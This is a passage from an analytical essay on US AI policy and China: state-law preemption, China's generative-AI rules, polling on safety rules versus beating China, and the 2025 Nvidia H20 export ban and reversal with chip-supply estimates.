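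A patchwork of state laws is most expensive when the laws contradict each other, because a company may have to build different versions of a product or leave a state. Schruers gave the example of states that require websites to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may collect to do it. His example comes from online safety law, though, and so far the frontier safety laws overlap more than they conflict. Complying with two laws that have similar requirements costs little more than complying with one. For example, California gives developers 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a company that always reports within 72 hours can meet both deadlines.

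His organisation, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131, or about one in nine, became law. Supporters of preemption tend to cite the total, as the White House did when it warned of "over 1,000 different AI bills".

Alexander thinks laws like Colorado's original one could do more damage than the safety laws. The Colorado kind affects every school, hospital or small business that uses AI for decisions, and some of them might decide not to use it. He also expects China to do best at putting AI to use across its economy. Smith similarly told the Senate that the country whose technology spreads most widely would win the race. If they are right, the China argument is stronger against rules for users of AI than against rules for the few companies that train frontier models.

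The industry's estimate fits that view. The association's chief economist calculated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. He relied on the association's own assumptions about productivity, and the figure does not measure the US lead over China.

### China's own rules

The White House said the December order would spare American companies "restrictions that their international competitors do not face". Chinese developers do face restrictions, and some are stricter than anything in SB 53.

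China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if it offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion. A 2024 technical standard calls for developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90% of the sampled answers are acceptable. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Unlike SB 53, these rules allow officials to keep a chatbot off the market, as they did with Baidu's.

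Chinese developers considerably narrowed the gap with American ones while these rules were in force, so binding regulation is compatible with fast progress. Chinese models might still have improved faster without any rules. The Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train and study a new model without seeking permission, and the burden falls mostly on products.

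The rules also don't show that China takes the same precautions as California. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values" and goes on to discrimination, trade secrets and personal rights. A model could meet the standard and still be able to help someone make a biological weapon.

### The case for one standard

The best argument for a national law barely depends on China. A frontier model is the same product in every state, so when California regulates it, people in Texas live with the result without having voted for it. A weapon built with a model's help could be used anywhere, and the federal government has classified intelligence about such threats and its own testers at CAISI. A single set of rules is also easier for small companies to follow.

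Some opponents of the moratorium accept much of this. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. The country's governors proposed a similar division in November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

The harder choice is whether federal law should set a floor or a ceiling for state AI laws. Under Trahan's floor, each state could still pass its own stricter law, so companies would lose much of the uniformity they want. A ceiling would give them uniformity, but if Congress set it too low, no state could correct the mistake. That is a serious worry because Congress has been slow to act on AI. A ceiling that expired after a few years would at least force Congress to revisit it.

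### Costs and benefits

The law professors Arbel and Tokson object to how the idea of a race shapes choices about regulation. Governments usually weigh what a rule costs an industry against the harm it prevents, as they do for medicines, toxic chemicals and cars. Treating AI as a race the country must win makes deregulation seem like a necessity rather than one option among several. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but say its value is limited, as in any other industry, because rivals copy advances quickly and the competition has no finish line.

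Cruz's hearing illustrates their complaint. He asked the witnesses how much strict regulation would harm America's chances, but not how much harm it might prevent. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call (*Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties*) that the competition is real, but people use it to "unlock" policies, including preemption, that should be judged on their own merits. Democrats also use the competition to promote policies. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has cited it in support of his bill to restrict chip sales.

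The objection to Abiri's view of what a lead is worth also applies to Arbel and Tokson's, since a small lead could grow once AI systems speed up their own development. They answer that improvements usually get harder to find, and that shortages of chips and electricity would let rivals catch up. That is plausible, but nobody has seen the whole process happen. They also argue that racing to build such systems before anyone can control them would be reckless for the winner as well.

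Someone who rejects all of that can still do the calculation they ask for. Alexander supposes that the safety laws halve the chance of an AI catastrophe in the near future and add 1% to training costs. The halving is a guess, but with fivefold growth the extra 1% means a delay of about two days, so the laws would be worth having even if they reduced the risk by far less than he supposes.

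## What the American public believes

Supporters of preemption warned that state AI laws would let China catch up. Many Americans think China is already ahead, but in most surveys they prefer stricter rules when pollsters make them choose. The margin is much smaller when the question mentions China.

### Who people think is ahead

From 22 to 28 June 2026, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked 3,488 adults from its standing panel whether the United States or China was more advanced in developing AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% chose China, 12% chose the United States, 18% thought the two were equal, and 33% were not sure.

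The 12% who chose the United States are right going by tests of the best models, where China trails by roughly four to eight months. But respondents may have been thinking of factory robots or how widely people use AI, and on those measures they could defend choosing China. Among both chatbot users and non-users, 36% said China was ahead, although users were less often unsure and more often chose the United States (16% against 9%).

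This belief is older than DeepSeek. In a 2018 survey for Zhang and Dafoe's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), each respondent rated either American or Chinese AI research against that of other industrialised countries. Only 10% called American research the best in the world and 7% said the same of Chinese research, but 45% rated Chinese research above average, compared with 36% for American research. The belief may partly reflect broader views of Chinese power. Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, found that nearly two-thirds of Americans think China's power in general equals or exceeds that of the United States.

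Estimates of how many Americans think their country leads in AI are not very stable. *People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026) reports a poll by the British firm Public First in which just over half of Americans saw the United States as the leader. Pew's survey the same month found a much smaller share, but it let people answer "equally advanced" or "not sure", and 51% did. Those extra options can hardly explain the whole difference, because nearly four in five of the people who chose them would have had to pick the United States instead to produce Public First's result. Many Americans probably have no settled view.

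### How much they value a lead

In Pew's survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. RAND had asked 2,000 members of its nationally representative panel a similar question in spring 2025, on a scale from 0 to 10. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or higher, including 37% who rated it 10. The results were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader.

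RAND took this as a "resounding yes" to the question of whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest America must win. That goes too far, because neither of its questions mentioned any tradeoffs. Support was weaker in a survey that let people reject the idea of a race. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that wants to ban all sales of advanced AI chips to China, had the polling firm YouGov interview 1,000 registered voters in early May 2026. A quarter chose the answer that AI is not a race and everyone benefits from technological progress. About half called winning very or somewhat important.

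In Pew's survey, the groups that placed more importance on American leadership in AI were less likely to think China was ahead. Leading was extremely or very important to 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, while 30% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats put China ahead. Men and women differed in the same way. RAND found that people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. It attributed this to attitudes towards China in general. Neither analysis compares how people who think China is ahead and everyone else view regulation, so neither shows whether that belief makes people more willing to give up safety rules.

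Support for keeping chips from China is high. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, 64% supported and 16% opposed restrictions on sharing AI hardware and software with China, Russia and other adversaries. American Compass asked about chips in two steps, with arguments on both sides, and found that 58% would ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33% would sell only older ones and 9% would sell the best. Among those who wanted restrictions, the most popular reason was that AI would be dangerous in the hands of an authoritarian government, ahead of building the biggest possible lead. Yet 66% of the full sample wanted Trump to seek a deal with China that would increase economic cooperation.

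### Choosing between rules and the lead

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, describes the Gallup survey that found the largest majority for safety rules. Gallup asked adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. Its partner was the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded to strengthen American competitiveness, so the result does not look like one the sponsor wanted.

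Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* (2025) offered voters a choice between "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" and fewer rules for the sake of innovation and competitiveness. Three other pollsters named China:

- In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for more caution in AI development, offered two ways to use America's advantage. One was to stop any country from building powerful AI, through safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements". The other was to build it as fast as possible and outpace China, TIME reported.
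- Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked which was the bigger risk, limited regulation of AI companies or strict regulation "that might allow countries like China to become the world leader".
- Politico's *Poll* (2026) asked whether to prioritise safe and well-regulated AI even if China develops faster, or speed to beat China even with fewer safeguards. It published separate results for Trump voters who do and do not identify with his MAGA movement.

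| Survey | Date | Sample | Names China? | For rules | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall (Gallup) | | US adults | No | 80% | 9% |
| Change Research | March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters | No | 62% | 20% |
| TIME (AI Policy Institute) | June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | Yes | 50% | 23% |
| Napolitan News Service | March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Yes | 43% | 33% |
| Politico | May 2026 | Non-MAGA Trump voters | Yes | 54% | |
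| Politico | May 2026 | MAGA Trump voters | Yes | 42% | 42% |

Other differences between the questions affect the margins. Napolitan attached a bad consequence to strict regulation but none to limited regulation. That favours the China argument, yet regulation still came out ahead. The AI Policy Institute's wording often leans the other way. In another question from its 2024 poll, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. But the careful approach meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so someone who feared China could easily choose it. When the institute asked about safety and staying ahead of China in a different way a month later, safety won by only 15 points, according to Digital Future Daily's *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024).

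*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's report on its own 2026 survey, puts support for federal oversight between 59% and 78%, depending on the wording. Given a choice between no regulation and "regulatory guardrails" against biological weapons and loss of human control, 78% chose the guardrails, but the question gave no argument for having no regulation. A smaller majority, 59%, supported government testing of advanced models for national security risks after reading that critics feared it would slow American AI development.

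The survey's question about sharing safety standards with other countries was the only one on new safety measures that named China in an objection. Respondents were told that opponents feared slower progress "while adversaries like China continue developing AI without restrictions". Overall, 55% supported shared standards and 26% opposed them. Among Republicans, 49% were in favor and 33% were opposed. The objection also mentioned foreign influence over American companies, so China may not be the reason people opposed the standards.

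Two widely shared results from 2026 are hard to assess because their published accounts give no percentages for the main claim. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed by Change Research from 3 to 7 April chose stricter rules even if that might cede the lead to China. Swartz works for the firm, which shares the detailed results only with account holders. He adds that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. This is a weaker result than the Republican majority the firm found a year earlier, when its question did not name China.

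The other result comes from the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations whose members stand to lose work to AI. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, reports that more people supported guardrails and copyright protection than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. A person could endorse all of these, so the result does not show which they would give up if they had to choose.

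### Asking the same people twice

*Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024) reports a survey that included the same question about AI policy before and after questions about China. The pollster McLaughlin & Associates and Gingrich360, the company of the former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich, questioned 2,000 registered voters in May 2024 for America's New Majority Project. They first asked whether policy should let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible or limit its development. They then told respondents that slowing down could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader, and asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety. 43% chose China becoming the leader, and 36% chose rapid development at home. Next they asked whether the party would keep to an international agreement, and 74% did not trust it at all to do so. They then repeated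 the first question.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Put limits on development | 66% | 50% |
| As quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% |

The lead for limits fell from 47 points to 17. America's New Majority Project concluded that the threat of China "can soften support for restrictions", but acknowledged that rapid development was still a minority position.

The survey had no comparison group that answered twice without hearing about China. Some people change their answer when asked a question again, and two questions in a row about the Communist Party make the pollster's purpose fairly obvious. Respondents also heard no argument for limits before answering again. The 16-point shift therefore probably overstates the effect of a passing mention of China. A long advertising campaign might have a larger effect than one survey, or it might provoke replies that cancel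 it out.

People can hear objections to regulation and still support it. For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 adults five arguments for compulsory AI testing and five against in the summer of 2025. Between 77% and 84% found each argument in favour convincing, and between 59% and 69% found each argument against convincing. After considering all ten, 79% supported testing, including 84% of Republicans. But the proposal concerned programs that decide on loans, jobs or medical cover, and none of the five objections mentioned China.

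### Experiments

To isolate the effect of the China argument, a researcher has to decide at random who hears it. Zhang and Dafoe came closest. Their survey had 2,000 respondents, according to its appendix, *Additional data analysis results*. Everyone in the experiment read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

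- A nationalist article said the United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior official of the National Security Council.
- A second said the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- A third gave the same warning with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the race worse. The other was that the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. On average, respondents weakly agreed with both.

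Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect. It reduced agreement with more military investment by 27% and made people more likely to see the two policies as alternatives. The nationalist article, the closest of the three to the China argument, changed little. One reason may be that even people who read no article had just learned that an arms race was starting, so the nationalist article added less to what its readers already knew. Zhang and Dafoe measured views on military spending and cooperation, not on safety rules for companies, four years before ChatGPT was released.

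There appears to be no newer randomised test of the China argument. The closest recent experiment is Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans, in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. Across all countries, they picked proposals that prioritised safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritised innovation, and this preference was among the strongest in the United States. This is good evidence that the preference for safety is not just a product of loaded questions. However, the experiment did not vary what respondents heard about a foreign rival.

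An inexpensive survey experiment could directly test whether beliefs about Chinese AI affect support for regulation. Researchers could randomly assign people to three groups, telling one that Chinese models are about to overtake American ones, telling another the measured gap, and telling the third nothing. They could then ask all three groups about a law like California's SB 53. Zhang and Dafoe called for research on the effect of accurate information about the two countries' abilities in 2019.

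### From opinions to votes

In a May 2026 Fox News poll of registered voters, 40% called federal action on AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But AI ranks low when people have to choose between issues. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) put it 29th of 39 issues in importance in a January survey of 8,559 people, though it had risen more than any other issue in a year. The firm also tests how well videos win support for Democrats, and some of its wording suits that purpose. In March it found that 58% would rather help workers who lose jobs to AI and 20% would rather help America "outcompete" the world, but it described the second choice as letting companies profit "while eliminating jobs in the US".

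People's behavior can also differ from what they tell pollsters. RAND points to the popularity of DeepSeek's app and the third of American adults who use TikTok. The Human Artistry Campaign calls AI a "vote-moving issue", but a preference stated in a survey does not show that anyone would change their vote over it. Doug Fiefia's primary victory in Utah is an actual election result, but it was a single race, and voters may have backed him for other reasons.

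Federal officials have not consistently followed majority opinion on state AI regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. The Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state AI laws fits that view, while Trump's order to challenge state laws goes against it. The same survey offers some support for preemption, since half of the respondents wanted states to regulate only until Congress passes a law. Politico found that 59% of Trump voters and 51% of Harris voters want the federal government to set the rules. Those majorities fit a national law much better than a freeze on state laws with nothing to replace them. Dean Ball, lead author of Trump's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters "by and large are not buying this idea" that no regulation is best.

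Public opinion may also follow politicians. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, published an assessment that concern about AI is bipartisan and that the public is "waiting to see what politicians will do". If the parties take clearly opposed positions on AI, their voters may well divide too, as they already do over how much an American lead matters.

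## The H20 chip, 2025: whether sales keep China dependent

Most voters in American Compass's survey wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China. Trump's officials came close to such a ban in April 2025, when they stopped Nvidia from selling Chinese companies the H20, the best chip it could still legally offer them. Three months later they reversed the decision, arguing that selling a weaker American chip would keep China dependent on American technology.

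### A chip made to fit the rules

Nvidia introduced the H20 in late 2023, after BIS closed the loophole that had allowed the H800. According to *Back to the Future*, a July 2025 analysis by Rhodium Group, which researches China's economy, Nvidia cut the chip's arithmetic power so far that it was poorly suited to training large models, but gave it memory that made it ideal for running them.

The H20 does 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 2,368. That is about half the licensing threshold and 15% of the H200's TPP. But its memory moves 4 terabytes a second, compared with 4.8 for the H200, and the 2023 thresholds did not cover memory speed.

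A chip running a language model fetches the weights again for every token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, and does about two operations with each weight. Take a model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes in all, answering a single user:

| Time per token | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching the weights | 17.5 milliseconds | 14.6 milliseconds |
| Arithmetic | 0.5 milliseconds | 0.07 milliseconds |

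The chip can calculate while it fetches, so the fetching sets the pace, and the H20 writes 83% as fast as the H200.

One fetch from memory can serve many users at once, but each user adds more arithmetic. In this example, arithmetic becomes the limit at about 37 simultaneous users on the H20 and about 200 on the H200. Long conversations make memory more of a constraint again, because the chip also has to fetch stored data about each one. Training processes thousands of tokens at a time, so arithmetic is the limit and the H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

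DeepSeek's R1 made the H20 more valuable, since reasoning models generate thousands of tokens before they answer. Rhodium Group reports that some in Washington concluded from R1 that export controls should cover chips for running models as well as chips for training them.

### The ban and the reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In a filing that month, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory speed or the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, neither of which the 2023 thresholds had covered. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* (Nellis and Freifeld) reports that the requirement also applied to the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. In its results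 for the quarter, Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion and a charge of $4.5 billion for inventory and purchase orders it no longer needed.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, met Trump on 10 July. Four days later the company said it had received assurances that it would get its licences.

It is unclear how much beliefs about Chinese chips influenced the reversal. The ban came on the day Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 125%, while China was restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets. In July officials claimed for the first time that the ban had always been a bargaining chip. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that lifting it was a concession in return for magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". The argument about dependence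 may therefore be partly an after-the-fact justification.

In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. Nvidia had estimated that it could have sold $8 billion of H20s in a single quarter (Newsio, 2025). The government's share of that would have been $1.2 billion. The payment did not improve security, and it reduced the revenue that was supposed to fund American research.

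### How sales are supposed to create dependence

The argument for selling starts with claims about Huawei. Huang told reporters in May that Chinese companies were "very, very talented and very determined", and that export controls had given them "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to move faster. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50% in about four years, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). TechSpot reported that David Sacks said in June that China was only one and a half to two years behind in chip design and that Huawei could soon be exporting. Lutnick said in an interview quoted by Quartz that China was "more than capable of building their own".

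If they were right, a ban would not leave Chinese companies without chips for long. It would mainly give Huawei their business.

Programs written with CUDA, Nvidia's software toolkit, do not run on Huawei's chips unless someone rewrites or translates them. Rhodium Group considers CUDA far easier to use than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia chips therefore has little commercial reason to switch, and the longer it stays with Nvidia, the more CUDA code it accumulates. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

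Huawei would then lose revenue and the customers who would have found faults in CANN and helped fix them. Sacks argued that Nvidia could take a large share of the Chinese market with a less capable chip, Wccftech reported. He also expected this to hold Huawei back abroad, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025).

The weakest step in the argument is the last, that Chinese customers would help pay for American research. Huang complained that the controls had cost American companies billions of dollars in sales (Reuters, *US Blocks on AI Chip Shipment to China Total Failure*, 2025). But Fortune (2025) reported in August that Nvidia's revenue had risen by more than 50% over the year, even though the ban had stopped its H20 sales for most of the quarter. There was little sign that Nvidia's research was short of money.

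Officials wanted to limit which chips China could buy. Lutnick described the H20 as America's "fourth best" chip and wanted to stay "one step ahead of what they can build". Rhodium Group calls this a sliding scale, because the United States would sell better chips as Huawei's improved. Rhodium expected officials to keep the controls on chipmaking equipment, so Huawei would have to compete with American chips while short of good machines.

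Sacks made the H20 sound less useful than it was. *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025) quotes him calling it a "deprecated chip". The H20 was well behind for training, but it came close to the H200 for running models, and BIS was still keeping the H200 from China.

### Beijing's response

The plan needed Chinese companies to buy the chips. In August 2025 Chinese authorities told technology companies to halt their H20 orders, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. The report also said that Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remark about addiction "insulting".

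Lutnick probably made matters worse, but Beijing was already moving in this direction. In 2024 its planning agency introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically barred new H20 installations, though it did not have to enforce them. Local governments were also building computing centres in 2025, often with implicit instructions to buy Chinese, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026).

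By December Sacks himself had doubts. Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200, and Sacks, citing news reports, said of the Chinese, "They're rejecting our chips." Bloomberg Government's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025) reports that he thought Beijing had worked out the American strategy, which Lutnick had already explained on television.

### The case against selling

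Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, argued the opposing case before a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. He had worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, and his company competes with Chinese developers, so he had reasons to defend the controls.

In his written testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) described Beijing's policy of "dual circulation" as an effort to make China independent of foreign inputs while making other countries dependent on Chinese products. On this view, China will buy American chips only until it can replace them. Meanwhile, those chips give it "breathing room" to build its own industry, as he thinks happened with 5G networks.

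Rhodium Group argues that under the sliding scale, supporting Huawei would also be a way to get better American chips, because Washington would allow better ones whenever Huawei improved. Chinese companies also have to plan for the possibility that the same president or a future one will cut them off again. Both considerations encourage them to keep paying for an alternative.

Chhabra also argued that limits on manufacturing, rather than a lack of customers, hold Chinese chipmakers back. China cannot legally buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, made only by the Dutch company ASML, that print the finest chip features. He estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and were made in greater numbers, "likely by two orders of magnitude".

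John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, had made a similar point in July. In a letter to Lutnick from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he argued that Chinese chipmakers could not match the quantities Nvidia could supply, so a ban was unlikely to shift demand to them. He thought Lutnick should compare the H20 with what China could make in quantity, and not with other American chips. (He also claimed that H20s had "directly enabled" R1, while DeepSeek says that it trained the model on H800s.)

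Moolenaar did not reject dependence as a goal. In a second letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed selling China chips only marginally better than its own, while capping its total computing power at 10% of America's. The cap would partly address Rhodium Group's objection, because a better Huawei chip would no longer let China buy unlimited numbers of better American ones. The cap would be hard to enforce, since officials would have to know how much computing power China has, including from smuggled and domestically made chips.

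### Whether an American chip replaces a Chinese one

The disagreement can be reduced to one number. Let d be the share of American chips sold to China that replace a Chinese chip the buyer would otherwise have got. If Nvidia sells N chips, then

sales lost by Chinese chipmakers = d × N,

chips added to China's total = (1 − d) × N.

The argument for sales requires nearly every H20 sold to replace a Huawei chip, so that sales hurt Huawei and add little to what China can do. Chhabra and Moolenaar think almost none do. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an H20 takes no sales from it and adds to China's computing power.

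The evidence officials had in the summer of 2025 favoured a low d. Jeffrey Kessler of BIS had told Congress that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. But Khaleej Times reports that the research firm IDC later counted about 812,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in 2025, about four times Kessler's figure.

Some of the difference comes from chips Huawei did not make in China. It had used two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, to obtain processor parts from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. According to Rhodium Group, some forecasters who counted those parts had expected 700,000 chips or more. IDC may also have included weaker chips that Kessler left out. Even so, Chhabra's "two orders of magnitude", which rested partly on Kessler's testimony, looks too high. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip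 autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.12 million high-end chips in 2026, about 13% of the world total. Other companies would ship about seven times as many. If those chips are four times as capable on average, they would provide about 27 times as much computing power.

Huawei's output has grown quickly but has so far remained below demand. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, fewer than customers wanted, and that the chip's price had risen by about 20%. SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures the chip, takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar chips.

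Many of SMIC's chips also come out faulty. According to Bloomberg figures in ServerNews' *Cambricon Technologies утроит выпуск ИИ-чипов, чтобы заместить ускорители NVIDIA в Китае*, only about 20% of the most advanced chips SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, work. The figure for TSMC's much finer process is at least 60%. Cambricon and Huawei compete for the same SMIC production lines.

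Memory is another bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reports that as late as November 2026 no Chinese manufacturer was producing it in volume, and Huawei was shipping its own version without naming the source.

All this suggests that d was low in 2025 and 2026. One forecast seems to point the other way. The investment bank Bernstein expected Huawei to take 55–60% of the Chinese market in 2026 if the United States blocked the H200, and 45–48% if it allowed sales, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. But Huawei's share can fall without its sales falling. Taking the middle of each range, Huawei would sell exactly as much in both cases if the H200 made the whole market

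57.5 ÷ 46.5 ≈ 1.24

times as large. Bernstein's shares are therefore compatible with a d of zero for Huawei.

Over several years, d could rise. As SMIC adds capacity, Huawei may begin to have more chips than customers, and companies invest more in factories when they expect to sell the output. Huang and Sacks's argument is stronger over that period. But if private demand is too low, the Chinese government can order state bodies to buy Huawei chips or pay for the factories itself, which weakens the argument.

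### How far China has replaced American chips

Nvidia's position in China has clearly weakened, but estimates of its remaining share vary widely. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026) gives IDC's figures for early 2026, which are based on the number of chips. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports a forecast for AI servers from TrendForce, a Taiwanese research firm. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) gives a separate forecast for high-end chips alone.

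| Source | What it measures | Period | Foreign share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, in Khaleej Times | AI chips shipped | 2025 | 59% | 41% |
| IDC, in The Standard | AI chips shipped | First half of 2026 | Nvidia alone 34% | At least 47% |
| TrendForce, in The Korea Times | AI server market | 2025 | 34% | About 66% |
| TrendForce, in The Korea Times | AI server market | 2026 (forecast) | 21% | Nearly 80% |
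| TrendForce | High-end AI chips | 2026 (forecast) | About 10% | Nearly 90% |

Huang gave an even lower figure for Nvidia in 2026: "In China, we have now dropped to zero." He was probably describing official sales of data-centre chips. IDC still counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of the year, but did not say which products they were or whether any were smuggled.

The forecasts have also changed quickly. In December 2025 TrendForce expected Chinese companies to supply about half of China's high-end AI chips in 2026. By August it expected nearly 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026). Chinese buyers gave lower figures. In a Bloomberg survey described in TrendForce's *Chinese Firms Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*, executives said that domestic products took 30% of their spending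 on AI chips and that they expected this to reach 46% within a year.

IDC's figures suggest that Chinese companies have replaced the missing foreign chips, at least in number. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips than a year earlier, but other suppliers shipped about 640,000 more, so the total grew by about 5%. Tom's Hardware had worried that the Chinese share could rise simply because foreign chips had gone and nothing had replaced them. Chinese companies would have to more than double their output in a year to keep the market at four million chips. Chhabra and Moolenaar seem to have underestimated how fast these companies could expand.

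These counts weight all chips equally, and much of the growth was in specialised chips, many of them for running models. Huawei's 950PR is also made mainly for running models. It reportedly does 2.8 times as much arithmetic as the H20, but that figure assumes 4-bit numbers, which the H20 does not handle natively. The 950PR's memory moves at most 1.6 terabytes a second, so fetching the 70-gigabyte model would take it 44 milliseconds per token, compared with 17.5 for the H20. For a single user, the H20, a chip from 2023 that Nvidia deliberately weakened, would still generate text more than twice as fast. Huawei's 950DT has faster memory and is meant to close that gap.

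Nvidia's hold on developers through its CUDA software has also weakened. DeepSeek worked with Huawei's engineers before releasing V4 in April 2026, and gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to the model. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek now runs its own service on Huawei chips. DeepSeek is the kind of developer Lutnick hoped to keep dependent on US technology, but one company's choice does not show that CUDA has lost its advantage, and Huawei's CANN software still has far fewer users.

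### China without the controls

Nvidia had nearly the whole Chinese market at the start of 2021. Rhodium Group thinks keeping China dependent was arguably viable until the October 2022 export controls, which it says "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research that also found the controls appear to have spurred China to replace foreign technology. In their own data, Chinese developers' copying of public AI projects rose most around announcements of export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. None of this evidence separates the effect of the controls from that of Beijing's own policies, which also favoured Chinese technology.

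Without any controls, Chinese companies would almost certainly have had more computing power in 2025, because they wanted more Nvidia chips than they could buy. The effect on Huawei is harder to judge. It would have had fewer customers, since most developers would have stayed with CUDA. But controls on chipmaking equipment have held Huawei back by keeping SMIC from buying better machines. Without controls, Huawei might have ended up with a smaller share of the Chinese market but much better chips.

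Selling chips while withholding the machines would have avoided that problem, and Lutnick and Sacks wanted something close to this in 2025. If the United States had chosen this policy in 2022, Nvidia might have kept most of its Chinese customers for years. China would still have worked on replacements. It had promised to do so long before, and the first Trump administration had already restricted Huawei and SMIC. But Chinese companies would have been under less pressure to use the replacements.

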